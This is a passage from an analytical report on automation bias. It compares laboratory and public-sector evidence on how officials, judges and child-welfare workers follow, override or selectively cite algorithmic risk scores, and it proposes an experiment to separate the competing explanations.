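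The workers also knew what the new allegation was, because a team member read it aloud before anyone looked at the score. The algorithm used families' past records but not the new allegation. Managers had trained the teams with examples in which the score and the allegation conflicted. A child with no record could have a low score even though the allegation was of sexual abuse, which state law required the teams to investigate. Another child could have a high score because of a long family history, even though the new allegation did not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

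Teams paid attention to the score, recording it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available, but they did not follow it mechanically. Having the score did not lead them to investigate more families overall, or more children with high scores. Yet when teams had the score, the children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Grimon and Mills infer from the teams' notes that the tool helped workers concentrate on what had changed in a family, perhaps because they spent less effort looking up its history.

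The effect on health is less certain than the 21% figure suggests. On a combined index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment, the improvement was 0.05 standard deviations (p = .046). The index is a proxy, since most maltreatment never leads to a hospital visit. The trial also measured the combined performance of workers and software, which can be good even when workers rely too much on the software. The students in the flight simulator usually followed the aid's wrong directives, but still did better overall with the aid than without it. Colorado teams could similarly have accepted some inaccurate scores and still protected more children than before.

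The trial also bears on selective adherence. Without the score, workers investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after the researchers allowed for underlying risk. With the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children. If they had used the score selectively, they would have disregarded low scores for children from a group they were inclined to suspect, but they seem to have heeded them. However, fewer than 200 of the children were Black, and the teams had to agree unanimously on each decision, which may have restrained individual prejudice in a way that is not possible when an official decides alone.

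There is less comparable evidence on judges. Grimon and Mills point out that a 2023 evaluation by Imai and colleagues covered only one judge, so its result could reflect that judge's habits as much as how courts behave in general.

### Was the advice wrong, and could people have known?

An experiment can test for overreliance only if the advice is wrong and people have evidence they could use to discover the mistake. Few of the experiments on public decisions met both conditions.

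| Experiment | Who decided | Was the advice wrong? | Was contrary evidence visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' contracts, 2020–21 (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc) | Dutch citizens and civil servants | Unknown, because the task had no correct answer | Yes, in the written evaluation |
| Risk of reoffending, 2019 (Green and Chen; Grgić-Hlača and colleagues) | Members of the public | Any forecast of this kind can be wrong | Only the details of the arrest |
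| Escape routes, 2021 (Selten and colleagues) | Dutch police officers | Unknown, because the task had no correct answer | Yes, when the advice conflicted with the map and crime report |
| Aircraft, 2025 (Kahn and colleagues) | Cadets, compared with young members of the public surveyed in 2022 | Yes, about half the time | Yes in the easier rounds, but not always in the harder ones |
| Child protection, 2020–22 (Grimon and Mills) | Social workers in Colorado | Sometimes, but the researchers planted no errors | Often, in the new allegation and family records |

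Only the aircraft task let researchers count how often people accepted wrong advice that they could have checked, and its participants were not yet officials. The Dutch experiments show that people will readily disagree with a score, but recognising a wrong score is a different skill. Suppose one benefits official overrides half of all high scores at random, while another overrides only the 6% that are wrong. The first official looks far more independent, but she catches only half of the errors and rejects half of the correct scores.

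## Why do the laboratory and public-sector experiments disagree?

Students in the flight simulator followed about two-thirds of the aid's wrong directives, but only about one in ten Dutch citizens followed a score that conflicted with a written evaluation. Part of the disagreement arises because the researchers counted different things as bias. The rest is harder to explain because the experiments differed in almost every other way. The aircraft identification task given to West Point cadets and members of the public is a useful comparison because it has something in common with both experiments.

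| | Flight simulator, 1998 (Skitka) | Teachers' contracts, 2020–21 (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc) | Aircraft identification, 2022 and 2025 (Kahn and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Students without the aid, for missed events only | People who saw the same score from consultants | The same people, in rounds with a human analyst's advice |
| Reliability of the aid | 94% of directives correct, which students could learn only from use | Described as 95% accurate, but participants had never used it | Right or wrong at random, and described as well tested or still in testing |
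| Contrary evidence | On the same screen, in other panels | In the same table as the score | In the picture, which people saw before the advice |
| Competing tasks | Steering and watching a map and gauges | None | None, but a limit of 7 or 10 seconds |
| Decisions per person | 100 events | 1 | 10 |
| Participants | 80 students | 1,509 citizens and 1,345 civil servants | 702 young members of the public and 236 cadets |

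### Two measures of automation bias

The flight researchers measured how often people followed a wrong aid against better evidence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc measured a difference:

share who follow the algorithm − share who follow a human expert giving the same advice

Suppose 60% of officials follow wrong advice, whether it comes from software or from a colleague. The flight measure of bias would be 60%, and the Dutch measure would be zero. If instead 3% followed the software and 1% followed the colleague, the flight measure would be only 3%, but the Dutch measure would show that officials were three times as likely to follow the software.

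An agency considering replacing expert assessors with software needs the Dutch measure, which shows whether staff will become more deferential. An agency that wants to know how many wrong refusals its staff will miss needs the flight measure. A wrong refusal harms the claimant just as much if the official would also have believed a colleague.

The result of the aircraft task was close to the first invented case. Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, the young public sample made a commission error, switching to its answer, 18.2% of the time. But across all rounds, these people changed their answers after 12.1% of AI recommendations and 11.1% of human ones, which is not a significant difference. The label "AI" therefore had little effect on how often they changed their answers.

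The experiments disagree only about commission errors. Neither could test for omission errors, in which people miss what an aid fails to report, because the Dutch task always included a score and the aircraft task let people change an answer only after they had received advice.

The choice of measure can't explain the whole disagreement. The Dutch rates are low even by the flight measure, and the evidence each group had makes the gap more puzzling. Skitka's students knew that the gauges were always right, whereas the Dutch participants had a score that was supposedly 95% accurate and an evaluation of unknown accuracy. Anyone who followed the more reliable source would have been more likely to follow the machine in the Dutch task than in the simulator.

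### When the evidence is in plain view

A student in the simulator had to look away from the steering task to check a gauge, while the Dutch participants saw the evaluation right beside the score. Three scenario studies by Skitka, in the same 1998 report as the flight experiment, had already tested whether this kind of visibility matters.

In the first experiment, 70 students imagined they were flying an airliner when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The flight computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student responded to this scenario 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges and with the nearest airport close or far away. The reliabilities were 50%, 80% and a top level that appears as 90% in some parts of the report and 99% in others.

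Skitka scored each choice +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so students chose the computer almost exactly half the time. By a rough calculation from the spread of the scores, the true figure could be between 46% and 55%. When one source was more reliable, most students followed it, and when the two were equally reliable, they split about evenly. The distance to the airport made no difference.

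Some students had leanings that do not show up in that average. The students' scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, so one group followed the computer about two-thirds of the time and another about one-third. An agency that hired only from the first group would see a bias toward following the computer.

Skitka concluded that students in the simulator followed wrong directives because they did not look at the gauges, rather than because they looked and disbelieved them. This is plausible, but the scenarios changed more than whether students saw the gauge readings. They also removed the steering task and the ten-second limit, and gave students exact reliability figures for both sources. Any of these changes could have helped the students.

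The other two scenarios tested a different explanation, that students in the simulator might have followed the aid because they preferred acting to waiting. The aid always told them to do something, while the gauges usually implied that they should do nothing or take a different action.

In the car scenario, 69 students imagined driving home late at night. For half of them, an on-board computer warned that the engine was overheating and advised them to stop, but the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the gauges showed the problem and the computer found nothing wrong. Students again showed no overall preference for the computer (an average of −0.01), but they tended to follow whichever source implied that they should stop. In a safe neighbourhood they were inclined to stop even when the less reliable source gave the warning, but in a dangerous one, where stopping was risky, they had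 no consistent preference.

The third scenario put 61 students in charge of a nuclear power station, with a computer and gauges that disagreed about whether the reactor was overheating. The average preference for the computer was 0.04, again close to zero. But students followed the computer in 68% of their choices when it advised an emergency shutdown, and followed the gauges in 69% when they indicated one. Students favoured a shutdown most strongly when leaving an overheating reactor running could release radioactivity, but they still favoured one when there was no danger to health.

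| Scenario | Students | Average preference for the computer | What changed with risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 70 | 0.01 | Nothing, since both sources advised turning off an engine |
| Car | 69 | −0.01 | Students leaned towards stopping only where it was safe to stop |
| Nuclear power station | 61 | 0.04 | Students leaned more towards a shutdown when inaction could harm people |

Some of the commission errors in the simulator may therefore reflect a preference for action. That preference could not have affected the Dutch results, because every participant had to end one teacher's contract and chose only whose. In the benefits office, a high score works more like the reactor alarm. It signals that something is wrong and that paying the advance could be costly, so the official might refuse even if the evidence slightly favors paying.

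Visibility helps to explain why the Dutch participants considered the evaluation, but not why about nine in ten preferred it to a 95% accurate score. Skitka's students usually chose the more reliable source when they saw both side by side. If the Dutch participants had done the same, they would have rejected the score only if they thought the evaluation was even more accurate or didn't believe the 95% figure.

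The form of the advice may have mattered. The simulator's aid told students which button to press, whereas the Dutch score made no recommendation, so participants had to infer that the teacher with a 4 should go. The evaluation also contained negative remarks about one of the other teachers, which gave participants a reason they could explain to someone else. These experiments did not test either possibility directly. Both would apply equally to a score from consultants, and participants did reject the consultants' score about as often as the algorithm's.

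### Experts, cadets and crowdworkers

The experiments may also disagree because their participants differed. In the aircraft task, Kahn and colleagues compared cadets with members of the public on the rounds where the AI was wrong and people could see enough to know it. After allowing for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it, they estimated that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2% of the time (15.0% to 21.3%). Error rates on the same task with the same kind of advice can therefore differ by a factor of about two depending on who takes part.

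The reason for the difference is less clear. The cadets were more doubtful about AI than the public. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, by 7 percentage points, while more of the public agreed than disagreed, by 27 points. But in the statistical model, people's background in AI did not predict their errors, which gives little support to the idea that education in AI protected the cadets. The cadets also differed from the public in nationality and in the year they took the survey.

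Accuracy in the practice rounds didn't predict errors either, which seems to count against the idea that cadets were better at recognising aircraft. But skill could still have had an effect that this result hides. The reported totals match the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice, so they apparently include rounds in which the wrong advice agreed with a person's wrong first answer. Nobody could switch to the AI's answer in those rounds. More skilful people would have had fewer of them, and so more chances to be misled, which could cancel out the effect of resisting bad advice better each time.

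A rough adjustment for this widens the gap between the groups from twofold to threefold. It assumes that people's first answers were as accurate as their practice answers (77% for cadets and 52% for the public). If so, cadets abandoned a correct answer for wrong AI advice about 11% of the time, and the public about 35%.

The choice of participants also seems to matter in studies of explainable AI, meaning systems that give reasons for their recommendations. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited crowdworkers for tasks they knew nothing about and had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two tested experts on tasks outside their normal work. Three tested experts on tasks like those in their jobs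 and found much weaker evidence of bias. These groups add up to ten, so Ziadeh and Knoche seem to have counted one study twice. All four studies that found no bias used experts on familiar tasks.

Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. Crowdworkers often earn more by finishing quickly, so they may accept an answer that a professional would check. But counting studies is a crude measure, because experts are hard to recruit and a small study can miss a real effect. Three of the seven studies with experts on familiar tasks still found some bias, so the pattern suggests that expertise and familiarity reduce bias but don't remove it.

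A more recent pathology study suggests how large the remaining effect might be. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports 560 AI-assisted assessments in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of them, the AI's advice led an expert to move an estimate across a 25% threshold. The change corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one 38 times. Those 38 cases are about 7% of all the assessments, which the study gives as the rate of automation bias. Because the total includes assessments in which the AI was right, the experts must have accepted more than 7% of its wrong advice. Time pressure did not make the errors more frequent, though it seemed to make them larger.

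These findings make it reasonable to expect less overreliance from an experienced official than from a crowdworker, but they don't explain why the Dutch results differ from the flight results. The citizens in the 2020 experiments came from an online panel and had no stake in the hypothetical choice of teachers. On Ziadeh and Knoche's account, such participants should have been especially ready to accept the score. They also had to predict someone's future performance from incomplete information, a kind of task linked in the review to more automation bias. Yet few of them followed the algorithm, while airline pilots and radiologists made commission errors in tasks close to their own work.

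### Experience with a reliable system

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that experience explains the difference. Pilots and doctors routinely use reliable automation and have learned to trust it, whereas many of the Dutch citizens had little idea how well an algorithm could perform, and the civil servants had just seen one fail badly. If they are right, public officials may defer more as they gain experience with systems that work well.

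The results for the consultants count against this explanation. Doubts about AI might lead someone to reject an algorithm's score, but they give no reason to reject the same score from a human expert. In the 2020 experiments, citizens rejected the two equally often, so they probably preferred the written evaluation for a reason that was not specific to algorithms. The explanation fits the civil servants better, because they followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants.

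Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also checked whether familiarity made a difference. Of the citizens who saw the algorithm's score in 2020, 21% said they already knew that public bodies used algorithms, but knowing this had no significant effect on whether they followed the score. This is weak evidence against the familiarity explanation, because knowing that a tax office uses an algorithm is very different from working with one that is right day after day.

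The students in the flight simulator are a better test of this explanation, because they were not pilots and had used the aid only in two five-minute practice runs. They still relied on it too much, so overreliance does not require years in a highly automated profession. But the students did see the aid get most things right over eight trials, so a narrower explanation is still possible, that people come to rely on a particular aid within an hour of using it. The Dutch participants could not have come to rely on the score in this way, because they read that it was 95% accurate, made one decision and never learned whether they were right.

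Being told that a system is reliable may affect people differently from seeing it succeed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research showing that early interactions with a system strongly shape how people use it later. But the evidence is inconsistent, since Beck and colleagues' crowdworkers showed no such effect. The mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions, but it had no group that started without them, so it can't show how much those ten contributed.

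Experience may also mislead people about how good an aid is. The preprint *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five studies with 1,351 participants and notes that most evidence on algorithm aversion and appreciation comes from one-off decisions. In its first study, experienced participants gave advice that favoured the option that was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average. As an invented example, suppose an aid saves an agency £10 in 94 cases out of 100 and costs it £200 in each of the other six. An official would nearly always see the aid succeed, but following it would lose the agency an average of £2.60 per case.

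Learned reliance therefore plausibly explains part of the disagreement, but the existing experiments do not isolate its effect. The students who had experience with the aid were also the ones who had to steer, watch several panels and respond within ten seconds.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call for studies in which people use an algorithm repeatedly. To explain the disagreement, researchers would also need to vary the other features that differ between the laboratory and public-sector experiments, one at a time.

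Researchers could ask benefits caseworkers and crowdworkers to decide 50 invented requests for advances, each with a known correct answer. The advice would be right in 47 cases and wrong in three, matching the 94% reliability of the simulator's directives. In those three, the file would contain a document that clearly showed the mistake. Some wrong recommendations would be to refuse and others to pay, to test whether people preferred to act on a warning.

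The researchers would then randomly vary four things:

- **Source.** Some participants would receive the advice from software, others from an experienced colleague, and a third group would receive none.
- **Visibility.** The contrary document would be either next to the recommendation or behind a link.
- **Experience.** Some participants would first decide 100 requests with the same adviser and learn the correct answers. Others would decide the same 100 requests without advice, learn the answers, and then read that the adviser was right 94% of the time. Both groups would have equal practice at the task itself.
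- **Competing work.** Some participants would have to answer messages while they decided.

The software would also record whether each official opened the hidden document, which would separate those who never looked from those who read the evidence and still followed the recommendation. Skitka could only infer this difference from her scenarios.

Each explanation predicts a different result. If the disagreement came mostly from the choice of measure, people would follow many wrong recommendations, but they would do so equally often whether the advice came from software or colleagues. If visibility were the main cause, errors would fall sharply when the document was shown next to the recommendation. If experience mattered most, people who had seen the adviser succeed would make more errors than those who had only read about its accuracy, even with the document in front of them. A large effect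 of competing work would suggest that attention explains the disagreement, and a consistent gap between caseworkers and crowdworkers would suggest that the difference in participants does.

Several explanations could be right at once, and testing them in combination takes many more people than testing one. Counting one wrong recommendation per person, researchers would need roughly 600 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share who follow it. They would need about 2,400 to have the same chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two such effects, for example if visibility mattered more after long experience. Counting all three wrong recommendations would reduce these numbers somewhat, but few agencies could spare that many caseworkers.

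## What do officials do with algorithmic advice in working agencies?

Few agencies could run that experiment. Most can count how often their staff follow the software, but they can't tell from the count alone which officials are careful and which are careless.

### What an agreement rate can show

Suppose fraud software makes 1,000 recommendations and gets 950 right. One official checks every case perfectly and overrides the 50 mistakes. Another overrides 50 cases that she picks at random. A third follows every recommendation without opening a file. (All the figures are invented for illustration.)

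| Official | Agreement with the software | Software mistakes caught | Correct recommendations rejected | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything perfectly | 95% | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides 50 cases at random | 95% | 2.5 on average | 47.5 on average | 95 |
| Follows everything | 100% | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The first two officials agree with the software equally often, but one of them overrides it at random and makes almost twice as many wrong decisions as the third, who never opens a file. An auditor who saw only the agreement rates would probably praise the first two and discipline the third.

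The rate at which officials agree with software is more useful if the agency also knows how accurate the software is. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and officials override only 10, they can't have caught more than 10 of the mistakes. This does not prove automation bias, because the files may have contained no sign of the others.

Agencies often don't know how accurate their software is, because their own decisions affect the outcomes it predicts. Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that an abuser will attack the same woman again. If they protect a woman with a high score and no attack follows, they can't tell whether the score was wrong or the protection worked. Catalonia's RisCanvi, which estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending, has the same problem, because prisoners who are kept inside can't reoffend outside. So does Poland's profiling of unemployed people, if the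 profile determines what help they get. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. It means we couldn't tell from a low override rate for any of these tools how many mistakes the staff had missed.

An override rate also doesn't measure what officials would have done without advice. If caseworkers' own judgments usually match the software's recommendations, overrides will be rare even if no caseworker looks at the scores.

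### A judge who saw the score in half the cases

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers dealt with this second problem by withholding the advice at random. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court employees calculated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for people who had just been arrested. The PSA uses age and criminal record to score the risks that someone will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return. The judge received a printout of the scores and recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit.

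*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,891 cases from the first year of a trial, all decided by the same judge. The percentages below come from counts from the same trial, published in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

| What the judge did | Without the printout (943 cases) | With the printout (948 cases) |
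|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the PSA's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Imposed cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Allowed a signature bond when the PSA recommended it | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Imposed cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in about three-quarters of the hearings with a printout and in seven out of ten without one, so the first figure alone would overstate the printout's influence. The printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points either way. If it never pushed the judge away from the recommendation, it changed the decision in about one in five of the cases where the judge would otherwise have disagreed.

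In Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts, judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation 70% of the time in cases where the judge did not receive it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores, write that 70% is the rate for judges who did receive it.

Imai and colleagues reported that the judge imposed cash bail about equally often with and without the tool's printout. But the printout made the judge more likely to follow both harsh and lenient recommendations, and the two changes cancelled out. An agency that tracked only the total number of people given cash bail would have concluded that the judge ignored the tool.

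Following the PSA more closely would not have helped. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as mistaken if the judge imposed cash bail on someone who would have behaved well without it, or gave a signature bond to someone who then missed court or committed a crime. Showing the judge the PSA printout made no significant difference to the rate of mistakes. The PSA alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who did not need it. A large language model deciding alone would also have done worse than the judge.

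The judge may have used the advice differently for men and women. With the printout, the share of women who got signature bonds rose from 79% to 84%, while the share of men fell from 74% to 72%. The data included only 400 women, so chance could easily explain the difference, and Imai and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive. They found little effect on racial differences.

The trial may understate the PSA's influence, because the same judge decided the cases with and without a printout. After seeing hundreds of printouts, a judge could learn what the tool tends to recommend and use that knowledge in cases without one.

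### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether officials notice wrong advice. Hotline workers there decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, which reflects the risk that the authorities will remove a child from home or receive another report about the child. When the predicted risk of removal is very high, the software marks the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

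The fault made the software read parts of some families' records as zero. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 and left out cases that the law required workers to investigate.

Workers were good at spotting families the software had scored too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the underrated families they visited, compared with 15% of the others, so the workers had apparently picked out families in need. Workers also investigated about the same share of the reports that the software should have marked as mandatory whatever score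 the screen showed, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

The workers were not as good at catching scores that were too high. Outside the top band, they investigated overrated families about as often as families correctly given the same score. They did better in the top band, where they investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory and 57% of those marked by mistake. Workers investigated around 45% of all reports, and many of the wrongly marked families probably needed a visit anyway, so the 57% is not a rate of commission errors like the one in the flight simulator.

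De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this performance. Workers knew what the caller had said, could look up the family's correct history in the county's records, and had done the job before the score existed. New recruits who have always had the tool might be less able to work without it, but a study of experienced staff can't test this.

The result is weakened because some of the recalculated scores used records that had changed since the call, for instance because officials had identified a different person as the perpetrator. If an investigation added information that raised the recalculated score, the software would seem to have underrated a family that workers had chosen to investigate, and the workers would look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the fault.

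The other weakness is that workers may have decided mostly from the call and the records, paying little attention to the score and not noticing any mistakes. They investigated 58% of the highest-risk cases before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards, which suggests that they did use the score. But if they investigated these cases equally often when the screen showed a far lower score, the displayed score can't explain the whole increase.

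A Maryland study cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. Judges tended to go along with recommendations that were mistakenly lenient towards violent offenders, but discounted those that were mistakenly severe. The Allegheny workers, by contrast, were better at correcting scores that were too low. Perhaps officials check hardest for the mistake they would most regret, which for a hotline worker is leaving a child in danger. If so, a benefits office that worries mainly about fraud may have trouble catching scores that are too high.

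### Did the workers reduce racial disparities?

In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) used corrected data from the same county to repeat their earlier study of how its workers treated Black and white children. The table gives the share of children whose families were investigated in cases where workers had a choice.

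| Who decided | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that workers reduced the tool's disparity by 10.8 points, but this compares the workers' decisions with what the tool would have decided alone, a system nobody used. The disparity in the workers' own decisions barely changed after the tool arrived. The figures are good evidence against letting the tool decide alone, but little evidence that it made the workers' decisions more equal.

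The hypothetical system would also have investigated more families than the workers did, because it would have selected every child rated high-risk, 58% of the total. A stricter rule that selected only the mandatory cases would still have selected 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 points. The loose threshold therefore does not explain all of the tool's disparity.

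De-Arteaga and colleagues also found no sign that the racial gap in investigations widened after the tool arrived, as it should have if workers had followed high scores mainly for Black families. Among the highest-risk cases, investigations rose for both groups, and slightly more for white children. Investigations of these cases also did not depend on how poor the family's neighbourhood was. This is encouraging evidence against selective adherence, at least in this county.

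The corrected data also overturned the original finding that the tool alone was more accurate than workers using it. In the first analysis, the tool alone would have been correct for 51.0% of children, and workers using it were correct for 46.5%. In the second, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers. Stapleton and colleagues no longer claim that either was more accurate. They also doubt that the comparison is fair, because it judges workers on how well they predicted the outcomes the tool was designed to predict, which workers did not see as their job.

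### Similar tools, different uses

After Allegheny County introduced its tool, workers investigated more of the highest-scoring families and fewer of the lower-scoring ones. In Grimon and Mills's trial of a similar tool in Colorado, access to the tool barely changed how often social workers investigated high-scoring or low-scoring children. By any measure of agreement, the workers would appear to have ignored it, yet children did better when the teams could see the score.

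Grimon and Mills suggest that a sensible worker might not visit more high-scoring families because, in the previous year, the agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the top score, so another visit might have achieved little. They also estimate what would have happened if the agency had required investigations of high-scoring children, and conclude that the teams' own choices probably worked better.

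For 11% of the children who should have had a score, teams tried to look it up but couldn't because of technical problems. These children later did about as well as the control group, which gives slight further support to the idea that the benefit came from seeing the score rather than from taking part in a trial.

The counties may have used their tools differently because their rules differed. Allegheny marked some investigations as mandatory, whereas Colorado left the teams free to ignore the score. Colorado's workers also discussed each family in teams. Two counties are too few to say which difference mattered, but evidence from Kentucky suggests that a recommendation can affect decisions independently of a score.

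### Kentucky's recommendations

Since 1976, Kentucky has used a formula to assess defendants before trial. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* describes the version that took effect in March 2011. That version gave each defendant up to 24 points and classed 0 to 5 as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Defendants with 13 and 14 points fell into different categories, though their predicted risks can't have differed much.

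Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which Kentucky's bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. For example, if judges would otherwise have been lenient to 30 out of 100 such defendants, the recommendation would have raised the number to about 40.

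Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge risks for a decision. If someone the judge releases commits a crime, the judge can point to the software's advice, but only if it recommended release. A judge may therefore defer to the software without believing that it is right.

Kentucky judges' response to the risk scores also weakened over time. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, the law professor Megan Stevenson wrote that there was "virtually no evidence" on how such tools affected incarceration or crime. According to The Intercept (2020), her study found that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the state made the assessments mandatory. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

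This is the opposite of what the theory of learned reliance predicts, which is that people check a machine less as they get used to it. Judges may have seen defendants whom the tool rated as low-risk commit crimes, and lost trust in it as Dietvorst's participants did. They may also have complied at first because the reform was new and prominent, then returned to old habits. Kentucky stopped using the 2011 version of its formula in July 2013, so judges were not responding to the same tool throughout. The release figures alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

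### Overrides by race

An earlier study by Albright (2019) examined whether Kentucky's judges overrode the tool equally often for Black and white defendants. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary, the racial gap in detention grew after the state introduced the tool because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and because judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

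Only the second reason suggests selective adherence. The first could widen the gap even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike. Suppose, with invented figures, that judges follow 80% of lenient recommendations in a county with 90 white and 10 Black defendants, and 40% in a county with 50 of each. Across both counties, about 66% of white defendants benefit from a lenient recommendation, compared with 47% of Black defendants. To tell whether prejudice explained the gap, an agency would have to compare decisions by the same judge or within the same county.

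Virginia's courts show a similar pattern. In 2003 the state introduced a sentencing tool that recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who compared Virginia with Kentucky, argued that the effects of such tools depend crucially on how judges use them. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac's later analysis of Virginia found that judges often departed from the advice. Age, marital status and employment were associated with departures towards leniency, while Black offenders tended to get longer sentences than the tool implied. The tool's influence declined over time here too.

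Some of these departures may have been deliberate policy. A judge may think that a young offender deserves a lighter sentence even if young people reoffend more often, since sentencing is not only about predicting reoffending. The same defence is hard to make for race. In a simulation, Stevenson and Doleac estimated that following the tool consistently would have shortened sentences, sent fewer people to prison and slightly increased reoffending. They had to assume that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, which may be too optimistic if judges imprisoned those who were more dangerous in ways the score missed.

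*Judging Risk*, which combined sentencing data with a survey of judges, found that Virginia's judges varied widely in their use of risk assessment and were quite divided in their attitudes toward it. A statewide override rate would therefore describe few of them well.

### Are judges' overrides any better than chance?

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made override decisions no better than random ones. Courts had assigned cases to judges at random, so the outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges gave some idea of what would have happened to people whom stricter judges detained. This helped with the selective labels problem.

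The remaining judges did better than the algorithm. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the study, these judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people with an address in another state, though this did little to predict how a defendant would behave. Both groups used information beyond the score, but only the better judges chose information that helped. The study covered 62 judges, so the number who beat the algorithm must have been small.

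An earlier study by Kleinberg and colleagues, described in the same review, suggests why overrides go wrong. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a risk of 48%. They put too much weight on the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and treating low-risk people harshly when the charge was serious. The charge is the most prominent fact at a bail hearing, as a foreign bank account might be in a benefits file.

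These findings seem to contradict those from Dane County, where the judge did better than the PSA would have done alone. The Dane County judge may have been one of the better ones, or the PSA may have been easier to outperform. Its formula was harsher than the judge, recommending cash bail in 36% of the cases without a printout, while the judge imposed it in 25%.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the court studies as a whole that risk scores have had at most modest effects and that the evidence does not suggest overreliance. They think this should calm fears of automation bias. Their conclusion is a fair summary of how judges behave on average, but one of the effects they cite is larger than they imply. They describe a review of 22 observational studies as reporting small reductions in incarceration, with an odds ratio of 0.63. If courts would otherwise jail 40 of 100 defendants, that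 ratio means they would jail about 30. However, more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the true effect may well be smaller.

The conclusion about overreliance is harder to accept, because most of these studies did not identify cases where the advice was wrong. The Allegheny and Maryland studies are better evidence because they used known errors, and in both, officials corrected one kind of error better than the other. Judges also differ from most street-level bureaucrats because they decide in open court after hearing from both sides, while a benefits official may have only a file.

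### Scores as justification

Officials can also use a score without letting it influence their decision. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts. The judges cited risk scores selectively in pretrial hearings, to justify punitive decisions. Citing a score helped them defend these decisions against competing demands to get through many cases with few resources, to protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions, and to follow the law under public scrutiny.

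Interviews can't establish how often judges did this, or whether they would have made the same decisions without a score. But the practice would make an agency's records overstate the software's influence. Suppose the benefits official has already decided to refuse a request because the claimant sounded evasive on the phone. If the score is 84, she writes that the software rated the claim high-risk. If it is 35, she writes about the call and does not mention the score. Anyone who read only her written reasons would think she relied heavily on the software, though it did not change her decision in either case. With a score of 84, the claimant would also have a harder time on appeal, because he would be arguing against a number that played no part in the refusal.

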